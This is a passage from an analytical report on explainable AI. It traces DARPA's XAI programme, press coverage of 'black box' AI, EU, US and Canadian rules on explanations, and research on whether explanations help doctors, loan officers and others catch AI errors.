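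Turek's most encouraging conclusion was that explanations help more when the AI is wrong and are especially valuable for unusual cases, which is when users most need help. However, he did not say what he counted as help or how explanations affected people when the AI was right. Suppose explanations stop a doctor from accepting three wrong diagnoses but also lead her to reject five correct ones. They have helped more when the AI was wrong, as Turek reported, but she makes two more errors than she would have without them.

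Turek gave no effect sizes for these conclusions. The only report he cited for them dates from May 2019, halfway through the four-year programme, and covers its first phase, so it is unclear how much the later evaluations contributed. He added that measurements can change over time, which is a reason for caution about single-session experiments.

One of the programme's studies did involve doctors. A team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists example images chosen to teach them how a piece of software detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Turek reported that the radiologists could predict the software's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. They had learned something about the software, which could help an engineer check how it behaves. But a radiologist who knows that the software will answer "collapsed lung" and cannot tell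 whether the lung has collapsed still does not know whether to accept the answer.

When users could give a self-driving car advice in the form of written rules, their trust rose well beyond what explanations alone achieved, and Turek reported that the advice also made the car safer. Users were giving information to the car, so the gain came from changing its behaviour rather than from judging it better.

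The official case for explanations changed little after these findings. Before its programme began, DARPA gave as its motive that autonomous systems would be less effective because they could not explain their decisions to users. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a page from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, gave the same motive after the programme had ended.

### From analysts to doctors, citizens and regulators

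DARPA designed its test problems around military work, but its officials soon extended the argument to other fields. Six months into the programme, Gunning's update *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) listed medicine, finance, law and transport alongside security and the military. The programme had not yet held its first formal evaluations, so it had no results to support the wider claim.

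The list of expected purposes also grew. By 2021, Turek expected explanations to help users justify actions they had already taken, and to help policymakers and regulators see that decisions were defensible and complied with the rules. An explanation can serve these purposes without improving any decisions. For example, a record of why the software recommended a strike may later satisfy an investigator even if the person who approved the strike never read it.

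European funders took up the subject with different people in mind. CHIST-ERA, an EU-supported network of research funders, offered about €16 million in its *Call 2019 for Research Proposals* (2019) for two topics, explainable machine learning and computing for environmental sustainability. Together, the topics drew 162 short proposals, according to ERA-LEARN's *CHIST-ERA Call 2019*.

In its advance notice of the call, CHIST-ERA (2019) described explanation as important for "the trust and social acceptance of AI", and predicted a future right to an explanation for people affected by a decision. Unlike DARPA, it did not specify that trust should be appropriate, and social acceptance is a different aim. If the public accepted a faulty system, that would be progress towards social acceptance but not towards appropriate trust. The explanation would also go to a different person. DARPA's analyst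 makes a decision with AI's help, whereas someone with a right to an explanation has usually been affected by a decision already made. An applicant whom a bank has turned down needs to know whether to challenge the result, or what to change before she applies again, rather than whether to rely on the bank's software.

In 2024 the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, invited bids for work on explainable and robust AI. *Explainable & Robust AI*, a presentation by Dham, an adviser at the EU Delegation to India, put the budget at €15 million, or €7.5 million per project, enough for two. Explanations were one of several requirements, according to the summary in the University of Calgary's *Horizon Europe*. A trustworthy system also had to be robust, safe and reliable in real conditions, and had to provide explanations "when relevant". A project could aim either for more reliable AI, with an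 awareness of its operating limits, or for more explainable and accountable AI.

An awareness of limits comes close to answering DARPA's question "When do you fail?", and it might help a test operator more than an explanation of any single decision. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for Proposals to develop More Robust and Trustworthy AI Models* treats trustworthiness mainly as a property of the system, whereas DARPA wanted users to judge the system correctly. Reliability alone does not achieve DARPA's aim, because even a very reliable AI is sometimes wrong and somebody has to notice. The Alliance's call also says that the research should increase trust and transparency with "an acceptable loss of accuracy and efficiency", so eight years after DARPA's call, funders still expected explanations to reduce accuracy.

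### The argument in the press

Journalists often argued more simply that people cannot see how AI reaches its decisions and so do not trust it, and that it must therefore explain itself. Nextgov, which covers technology in the US government, began its news report on the 2016 call, *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself*, with the first two steps of this argument. It reported that people would not make full use of AI until they trusted it not to fail, and that DARPA wanted to find out whether explanations increase trust. But DARPA had asked for appropriate trust, which sometimes means trusting a system less.

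AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, a defence trade press article that draws on an interview with Gunning, also focuses on underuse. According to the article, AI has not reached its potential in critical work because its opacity causes a "trust problem". Neither article dwells on the risk that people might trust an opaque system too much.

*Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, published on the technology blog TechTalks in January 2019, argued that doctors have to know the reasoning behind an AI's treatment recommendation in order to trust it, as do judges who use a prediction of reoffending to pass sentence. It argued partly on moral grounds that a person who takes responsibility for such a decision should be able to see every step behind it. That may be a good principle, but seeing the steps would not necessarily help a judge tell a good prediction from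 a bad one.

A few months later, Handschuh (2019) gave a different reason in *Explainable AI*, an opinion piece for the University of St. Gallen. He hoped that explanations would let people without technical training understand an algorithm and spot unfairness and bias. For him, a successful explanation might well lower people's trust.

The most detailed evidence on how journalists write about opacity comes from *Looking inside the black box* (2025), a study of German-language articles that contain the phrase "black box". Linguists and communication researchers randomly chose eight articles for each month from 2020 to 2022, 288 in all, from 126 publications, mainly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They recorded what each "black box" referred to, which ideas accompanied it, and whether the tone was positive, neutral or negative.

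AI was the subject in 43 cases, fewer than finance and the economy (90), transport (58) or politics (45). The tone was negative in 33 of the 43, neutral in 16 and positive in five, with 11 cases counted under two of these headings. Traceability was the idea that most often accompanied AI, a category covering questions about how a decision came about and demands that people be able to follow it. In March 2022, for example, the website silicon.de published an interview arguing that AI in medical technology, vehicles and industrial systems must not be a black box. Some articles presented explainable AI as the solution. *Maschinenmarkt*, an engineering magazine, assured readers in February 2021 that with the right tools a neural network need not remain a black box.

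Distrust was less prominent. The researchers' category for uncertainty, which often included mistrust and scepticism, appeared alongside AI less often than traceability, lack of knowledge or opacity did. So the journalists in this sample called for explanations more readily than they reported distrust, although distrust is supposed to connect opacity with the need for explanations. The phrase itself may partly account for the negative tone, since articles that applied it to finance were also almost uniformly negative.

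The phrase has a more favourable history in engineering. Journalists wrote neutrally or positively about the black boxes in aircraft, sealed recorders that help investigators establish why a plane crashed. Programmers use the term for code whose inner workings they can safely ignore. One computer scientist quoted in the study explains that a programmer who needs a square root has to know that a function calculates it, but not how. Programmers rely on such functions because they have good reason to think the results are correct. Users can therefore trust an opaque system if they have other evidence that it works. Unlike a square-root function, the chest X-ray software is sometimes wrong, and the doctor needs to know when.

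Every article in the German study contains the words "black box", so the study cannot show how often coverage of AI raises the problem of opacity. The researchers settled their classifications by discussion and did not test whether independent coders would agree. They do not claim that their selection is representative.

There is even less systematic evidence on the English-language press. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) used software to analyse 3,098 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, and found that coverage grew rapidly in the mid-2010s and became more critical over time. It tracked the risks of surveillance, biased data, cyber-attacks and disinformation, but not opacity, and noted that few studies of AI news existed. Neither study measures how often journalists claim that explanations will lead people to trust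 AI, or to trust it appropriately. Both stop by the end of 2022, just as ChatGPT was bringing fluent AI-written rationales to a mass audience.

Press coverage since then has included a different argument, though individual articles can't show how common it is. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), published in September by the business technology site iStart, reports on an experiment in which 228 evaluators followed AI advice more often, but decided no better, when it came with a written explanation. Wright describes explainability as a "holy grail" that regulators want and vendors advertise. She warns that explanations can make a wrong recommendation harder to reject, whereas Nextgov reported in 2016 that people might not trust AI enough without them.

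## What do laws and official guidance expect explanations to do?

Some rules are meant to provide explanations to the person using the AI, such as a doctor reading a chest X-ray, and others to the person affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant. An explanation that is good enough for one may be useless to the other.

### Rules for the person using the AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a bank.

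Article 13 requires the instructions that come with a system to give its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. The instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". Article 13 does not require the doctor's red patch or any other local explanation. The compulsory information relates to DARPA's question "When do you fail?" rather than its two why-questions.

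The European Parliament's 2023 amendments would have required that users generally know how an AI system works and can explain its decisions to the people affected, according to *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024). The adopted article returned to a narrower requirement, that users be able to interpret the system's output, much as the European Commission had proposed in 2021.

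Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to decide "in any particular situation, not to use" the system, or to override its output. The article therefore covers both the decision to consult the AI and the decision to accept its advice. A doctor, for example, can leave the software off for one patient, or look at its diagnosis and reject it.

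Being aware of automation bias may not protect people from it. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulation, many students followed the automated aid even when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the high-risk duties when it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start. According to its recitals, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems used in lending, recruitment, policing and the courts now have until 2 December 2027, and medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already on sale by its deadline will fall under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although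 systems meant for public authorities face a stricter rule. A private hospital could therefore buy X-ray software in 2027 and use it for years without Article 13 applying to it.

Developers and deployers already have a related duty to support the AI literacy of staff who operate AI systems (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Such training comes before any particular case, so it could help a doctor decide when to consult the software as well as when to believe it.

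### The American exemption for advice that clinicians can review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from the rules for medical devices. One condition is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on it. The EU requires transparency in addition to other duties on systems it regulates, whereas the US exemption lets transparency replace a regulator's assessment of whether the software is safe and effective. The exemption is sound only if clinicians examine the basis and can tell good recommendations from bad ones, but a developer can meet the condition just by making that review possible.

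The chest X-ray software could not qualify, because the exemption excludes programs that analyse medical images. Chatbots for patients don't qualify either, because the exemption covers only advice to health professionals. A program that uses a patient's records to recommend a drug, and cites the treatment guideline it followed, is more likely to qualify. The doctor can look up the guideline and see whether it fits the patient.

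The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to develop it and how well it performed in validation studies. Much of this is global explanation or test results. The FDA also doubts that clinicians facing urgent decisions have time to review the basis for the software's advice, so software for emergencies generally remains a regulated device.

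In 2022 the FDA treated software that gives a single specific recommendation as a device, partly because of automation bias. The revision relaxed this restriction, and the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. More depends on a doctor's review when she sees a single recommendation, because she has no list of options to remind her that she has a choice to make.

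### Rights for the person affected

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, report that some scholars saw the GDPR as a workable framework for explaining automated decisions, while others found it too vague to put into practice.

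In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what companies must explain about automated decisions, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

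The court also suggested that it might be enough for the company to tell the customer how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. This counterfactual explanation suits the court's purpose of helping people use their rights to express their view and contest the decision. A customer who learns that one fewer unpaid bill would have changed the result can check whether that bill was really unpaid. But the explanation would do little to help the phone company judge whether the score correctly predicted the customer's payments.

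The GDPR's rule applies only to automated decisions, so a person's rights depend on how much someone else relies on the system's output. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The rule may therefore cover an applicant if the loan officer nearly always follows the score, but may not if the officer gives real weight to other evidence.

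Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap by covering decisions that people base on a high-risk system's output. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, an affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, notes that the Commission's original proposal contained no such right. It questions how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already gives a right to explanation, but concludes that the article can still be useful.

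According to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the right does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, or to systems used as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as lending and recruitment. The chest X-ray software is high-risk under Annex I instead, because it is a medical device. A patient whose cancer it missed would therefore have no right under Article 86 to learn what part it played.

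It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Under the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, provisions without a special date have applied since 2 August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and most of the rules that define which systems are high-risk are delayed until December 2027.

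In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled rejected loan applicants to specific reasons since the 1970s, long before most lenders used machine learning. Canada's federal government must give a meaningful explanation when it denies someone a service with the help of an automated system, unless the system is at the lowest of four impact levels.

American courts have been less demanding about criminal sentences. Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge had violated his right to due process by considering a risk score whose workings were secret. The state's supreme court rejected his claim in 2016, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* treats the case as evidence of a gap in accountability. The Wisconsin court required that judges receive written warnings about the score's limitations, including doubts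 about its treatment of minority defendants. These warnings might help a judge decide how much weight to give such scores in general, but she can't use them to determine whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What it should let them do | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations that use high-risk AI, and the people overseeing it | Interpret outputs, and decline to use or override the system | Delayed to December 2027, or August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
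| US exemption for clinical software | Clinicians | Review the basis of a recommendation without relying primarily on it | Applies, with revised FDA guidance |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People subject to automated decisions | Understand and contest the decision | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI | Learn the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Apparently applies, but depends partly on delayed rules |
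| Canadian rules on automated decisions | People whom the federal government denies a service | Understand the refusal | Applies to systems above the lowest impact level |

### Trust in official guidance

Non-binding official guidance tends to describe the purpose of explanation more loosely, often as trust. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a policy briefing on explainable AI in 2019. Brookings summarises the briefing's first goal as giving users "confidence that an AI system is an effective tool for the purpose". The European Commission's expert group on AI likewise described explicability, its term for the idea, as crucial to users' trust. Both goals are less demanding than the appropriate trust that DARPA wanted.

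In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement standards agency, proposed that a system should supply explanations, that people should find them meaningful, and that they should accurately reflect how the system works. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. NIST expected this principle to increase trust by preventing misleading or dangerous outputs. If this works, a doctor gets no diagnosis for a scan that the system cannot handle, which is probably safer than a wrong diagnosis with an explanation.

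The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose AI principles dozens of governments have endorsed, focuses on the people affected by an AI system, who should be able to understand its output and challenge it if it harms them. The OECD includes this in its principles for "trustworthy" AI, but people can successfully challenge an output without trusting the system.

*Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, gives the most practical advice. It separates explanations of an outcome from explanations of the process behind a system, and describes six types. One type gives the rationale for a decision, and the other five cover who is responsible, what data the system used, and what the organisation did about fairness, safety and performance, and wider impact. A patient may care more about who will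 correct a mistake than about which pixels in a scan most affected the result.

### What reviews of these policies found

Nannini and colleagues compared government communications, reports, regulations and technical standards from the EU, US and UK, dating from 2018 onwards. They identified common themes and checked them against research on explainability. They found that policies often relied on coarse ideas of what an explanation is. Some used the term "end-users" without making clear whether the term meant the people who operate an AI system or the people it affects.

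The policies also treated explainability mainly as a way to manage risk, and gave little power to the people receiving explanations. NIST had published careful work on the psychology of explanation, but its own *Risk Management Framework* of January 2023 gave only a general overview, with no specific requirements for different users. The researchers worried that this vagueness would let companies choose whichever explanations were easiest to produce or made them look best.

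Nannini and colleagues reviewed several laws while they were still in draft. Since then, Article 86 and the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling have improved the position of affected people in Europe by defining more clearly the right to an explanation, which Nannini and colleagues had found very vague. Their criticism still applies to the rules for users, because Article 13 does not specify what kind of explanation a doctor should get or require evidence that it helps her.

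Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025), in *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, looked at a wider range of laws in less technical detail. They searched policy databases and the web in 2022 and 2023 and found 129 AI regulations, proposed or enacted between July 2016 and October 2023. They read each one and found no transparency requirements in 48. The other 81 contained 157 requirements, which they sorted into six groups by theme.

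| Type of requirement | Share of the 157 requirements |
|---|---|
| Assessments of risk or impact | 35% |
| Disclosure that AI is in use | 27% |
| Audits | 16% |
| Inventories of AI systems | 13% |
| A human in the loop | 8% |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) | 1% |

Explaining outputs is not among the six. Most of these requirements produce information about a system or an organisation, for regulators or the public. A doctor could not use an inventory, for example, to judge a diagnosis. Some requirements concern whether to use AI at all. A bill proposed in Illinois would have required hospitals to tell patients when diagnostic AI was in use and let them ask for a human assessment instead. Patients could have done so without understanding how the AI works.

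The figures are a poor guide to what the law requires worldwide. Ninety percent of the regulations were American, and 55% were not in force because they had not yet been enacted or had lapsed. The researchers also left out general data protection laws, including Europe's main source of explanation rights, and they may have counted some demands for explanation under another heading. Their sample includes the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which has a principle called "Notice and Explanation". Still, if lawmakers had commonly required explanations of individual outputs, the researchers would probably have found a separate group of such requirements in a sample this size.

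### Conflicting goals, weak explanations and impossible duties

Critics disagree about what is wrong with these policies. Jessica Newman, who wrote the Brookings article, thinks the problem is that different groups want explanations for incompatible reasons. Engineers want to find faults and improve a system. The people who deploy it want to know its strengths and weaknesses and predict what it will do. Policymakers want public confidence, protection against bias, compliance with the rules, and some control for the people affected. If engineers keep changing a model to fix its faults, what its users have learned about when it fails may become outdated.

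Newman argues that explanations usually serve engineers better than outside users. She cites interviews with about 30 people at 20 organisations that used explanation methods, mostly for internal checks. Their engineers used local explanations to find out whether a model had picked up a misleading pattern. Giving explanations to outside users raised privacy and quality problems, and many organisations were unclear about the purpose of such explanations. A law that requires only "explainability" could therefore reward tools that companies had already built for their engineers.

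Witzel and colleagues, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argue that post-hoc explanations only estimate what a model did and can conceal errors or bias. They would allow such explanations in policing, finance and health care only as a last resort, if at all, and prefer models that people can understand directly. They say few policies mention this distinction, and cite a report from Canada's financial regulator as a rare exception.

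This complaint about the drafting is fair, because a bank and its regulator could both call a system explainable when one means a readable points score and the other a rough approximation of a neural network. But Witzel and her co-authors run PolyML, which develops explainable models, and an appendix to their paper presents a new technique of the kind they recommend. They also leave out generative AI, so their remedy does not cover the chatbots that many judges and patients now consult.

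Ben Green's objection goes further, because better explanations might not answer it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials may override the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful", for example by giving officials explanations and training. Drawing on experiments and studies of officials at work, Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. They accept wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

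Green argues that a weak safeguard can do more harm than none. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame her when the algorithm goes wrong. He would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the plan. A hospital that followed this approach would test whether its own doctors catch the X-ray software's mistakes when the red patch is on the screen. Article 14, by contrast, requires a design that enables oversight but doesn't require proof that the overseers succeed.

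Green studied government algorithms, most of them simpler than today's systems, so his conclusion may not carry over to every clinic or bank. His conclusion also depends on experiments on how people use advice and explanations, and the results are more mixed for some tasks than for others.

### Explanation as a right

Supporters of explanation laws can accept much of this without changing their position. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, argues that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know the reasons for it. That argument does not depend on explanations helping people rely on AI more wisely. BEUC campaigned for Article 86, so it has an interest in the article's success.

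Suppose a bank's software recommends rejecting 100 loan applicants, and the loan officer rejects them all. In eight cases, the software used a record of a debt that the applicant had already repaid. The officer has no way to tell, and an explanation on her screen that mentions "outstanding debt" will probably reassure her. If the bank gives the same explanation to the applicants, those eight will recognise the mistake because they know they repaid the debt. Researchers who measured only the officer's reliance on the software would conclude that the explanation was useless.

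In 2020, the government in England cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and used a formula to help set students' grades. Students learned that the formula took account of their school's past results, which favoured students at successful schools. They protested, and the government abandoned the formula within days. Newman uses the episode to show that understanding an algorithm does not make people trust it. The explanation also helped students hold the government to account, because it lowered their trust in the formula.

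Faithfulness matters at least as much for appeals as for advice. An applicant who gets a plausible but false reason will dispute the wrong point in her appeal, and the bank has a motive to choose the reason that is hardest to dispute. Nannini and colleagues note that companies may resist giving explanations because claimants could use them as evidence in court. A right to explanation also helps only people who ask for one and have somewhere to complain. Even then, many patients could not use the explanation, because spotting a misread scan takes medical training, unlike recognising a debt one has repaid.

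Some wrongs don't show up in any single explanation. A rejected job applicant may learn that the software marked her down for a gap in employment, but she can't see whether it penalizes women's gaps more than men's. Someone has to compare many decisions to find out, which is why New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Courts may also need records more than explanations. The European Commission proposed a liability law in 2022, since withdrawn, that would have let judges order companies to disclose logs, documentation and datasets to people who claimed that a high-risk system had harmed them.

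## How could an explanation show that AI advice is wrong?

Suppose the chest X-ray software identifies a patch as cancer, but the doctor was right when she first took it for an old scar. People who call for explanations hope that she will look at the red colouring, see that something is wrong and keep her own diagnosis. That can happen only if the colouring reflects what the model relied on and looks different from the colouring she sees when the software is right. She also has to look at it, know enough to notice the difference, and act on it.

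A mistake can go uncorrected if any of these five conditions fails, so correction can be unlikely even when each condition is fairly likely to hold. If each held for 80% of the AI's mistakes, independently of the others, the explanation would lead the doctor to correct only about 33% of them (0.8 to the fifth power). In practice the conditions are not independent, and she can sometimes correct a mistake without a faithful explanation.

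### Where an explanation can fail

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know what the model actually relies on. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, trained a model to grade brain tumours in artificial MRI images. Each case had four types of scan, and tests confirmed that the model relied on the tumour in only one type. They then applied 16 heat-map methods and measured how much of the colouring on that scan fell on the tumour. The best method averaged 49% and the worst 2%.

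They also showed heat maps to six neurosurgeons, who tended to assume the maps were faithful and to accept or reject the AI's suggestion depending on whether the map made medical sense. If a map is unfaithful, doctors can learn little from it about how the software reached its answer, whether or not it makes medical sense.

Five of the six neurosurgeons said they would be most likely to look at a heat map when they doubted the AI's prediction. Five also chose a more general answer, to verify the AI's decisions. A doctor who has made the same mistake as the AI won't doubt its prediction, so she may skip the explanation that could have exposed the error.

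Other people look at the explanation but can't use it. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of prostate cancer, where a viewer has to know where the prostate is in the image and that dark areas can indicate a tumour, and most patients know neither. The paper adds that people who notice a mismatch often find it easier to explain it away. A doctor who rejects the advice still has to make the diagnosis herself, and she may get it wrong.

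### How much does a plausible explanation prove?

An explanation can't help if it looks the same for right and wrong advice. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) calls a heat map for pneumonia plausible if it highlights the areas of the lungs where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. A plausible map is weaker evidence that the AI is right if such maps often accompany wrong answers too.

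Suppose a doctor uses an AI that is right 80% of the time and gives plausible explanations for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Before the doctor sees an explanation, the odds that the advice is right are 4 to 1. A plausible explanation multiplies those odds by 90/85, which raises them to about 4.2 to 1, so the chance that the advice is right rises only from 80% to about 81%.

If plausible explanations accompany only 30% of wrong answers, seeing one triples the odds that the advice is right to 12 to 1, or about 92%. An implausible explanation changes the odds even more. It now accompanies 10% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so seeing one divides the odds by seven and lowers the chance that the advice is right to about 36%.

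The table shows the same figures for 1,000 scans. Its labels come from *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), a study in which 85 doctors and medical students examined chest X-rays. The researchers sorted explanations by whether the AI's advice was right and by how medically accurate radiologists found the explanation. Medical accuracy is close to plausibility but not identical to it.

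| Type of explanation | AI's advice | Example from the X-ray study | Scans, if 85% of wrong answers look plausible | Scans, if 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Right | Pneumonia, with a highly rated explanation | 720 | 720 |
| Confusing | Right | Inhaled material in the lungs, with a poorly rated explanation | 80 | 80 |
| Misleading | Wrong | Bleeding in the lungs, with a highly rated explanation | 170 | 60 |
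| Revealing | Wrong | Collapsed lung tissue, with a poorly rated explanation | 30 | 140 |

Suppose the doctor working alone is right on 70% of scans, whatever the explanation looks like. In the 85% column, the AI is right on 80 of the 110 scans with implausible explanations, or 73%. If she has no other information, she should follow the AI even when its explanation looks bad, so reading explanations cannot improve her score. In the 30% column, she should use her own diagnosis for the 220 scans with implausible explanations. She would get 154 of them right, compared with the AI's 80, and the total number of correct diagnoses would rise from 800 to 874.

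In practice, heat maps may be closer to the weaker case. Jin and colleagues found that, on scans from real patients, plausibility scores for 12 of the 16 methods differed statistically between right and wrong predictions. But the scores overlapped so much that a doctor could hardly use them to spot an error. The neurosurgeons also disagreed about which maps were good, with an agreement of 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

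*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an extreme example, with two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog. One explains why the photograph might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute, but the maps look essentially the same. Such maps often highlight edges, whichever label they are meant to explain.

A wrong answer can also have a sensible explanation. Fok and Weld describe a film review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so the explanation looks fine unless the user reads the rest of the review. Some explanations expose a fatal flaw, as when a lung cancer classifier highlights a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think such cases are rare.

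### When is checking worth the effort?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice, whereas some researchers attribute it to biases that people can't easily avoid. People can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, do the task alone, or check the answer, perhaps with the help of an explanation. They weigh the time and effort each option takes against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. For example, the researchers point out that people rarely use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss, although it would save them writing one.

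They give their account in words, but a simple inequality captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile when:

chance the advice is wrong × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a loan officer's software recommends approving a loan, and a bad loan costs the bank €1,000. She thinks the software is wrong 10% of the time, and a thorough check would catch half of its mistakes, so a check would save €50 on average (0.1 × 0.5 × €1,000). Going through the whole file would take two hours and cost €80 of her time, so she approves the loan without checking. If an explanation shows that the recommendation depends on one payslip, she might be able to do an equally good check in 15 minutes, for €10, which is less than the €50 it would save.

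But the explanation may also change her opinion of the software. Suppose the explanation lists a dozen sensible factors with precise weights, and she concludes that the software is wrong only 1% of the time. A check now seems worth €5, less than the €10 it costs, so she approves the loan unchecked again. If the software is still wrong 10% of the time, she has passed up a check worth €50. If every officer at the bank draws the same conclusion, nobody checks the software's advice, even though checking has become much cheaper.

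Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that high stakes should discourage overreliance because a correct decision is worth more. However, the loss in the inequality includes only what the person deciding cares about. If the software wrongly recommends rejecting a good applicant, most of the harm falls on the applicant, so the officer may see little reason to check.

On this account, explanations have often failed to reduce overreliance partly because many were as hard to check as the task was to do. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the reading task, so people had little reason to check. Similarly, someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal gains little from the AI's estimate for each ingredient,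 because those estimates are as hard to judge as the total.

Vasconcelos and her colleagues tested their account on crowdworkers solving mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. But the researchers had designed the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, a path that went through a wall. They caution that methods such as SHAP only roughly show what influenced an output and don't necessarily show whether the output is right.

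### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Fok and Weld make the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For example, finding a route through a large maze is slow, but checking one that is already drawn is quick. They compare this to a class of computer science problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as colouring a network of points with three colours so that no two connected points match.

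Whether an explanation settles the question matters more than what kind of explanation it is. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted source, the user can accept the answer at once. The same kind of highlighting in the film review doesn't prove that the AI's answer is right.

An explanation can be useful without proving everything. Fok and Weld think that a drawing of 90% of the route through a maze might save enough effort to help. But if a route runs into a wall, the user learns only that this route fails, and the maze may still have an exit. And if the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one of them is little help, because the user needs to see the shortest route to each.

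On this view, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than Rudin and many other researchers assume. If a program recommends a drug and the treatment guideline it cites fits the patient, the doctor has good reason to accept the advice, even if the program reached it some other way. A complete list of a large model's weights would be faithful but useless to her. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI is good at.

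To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from published studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's advice, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with the AI's recommendations and confidence scores but no explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, which may have influenced their judgments.

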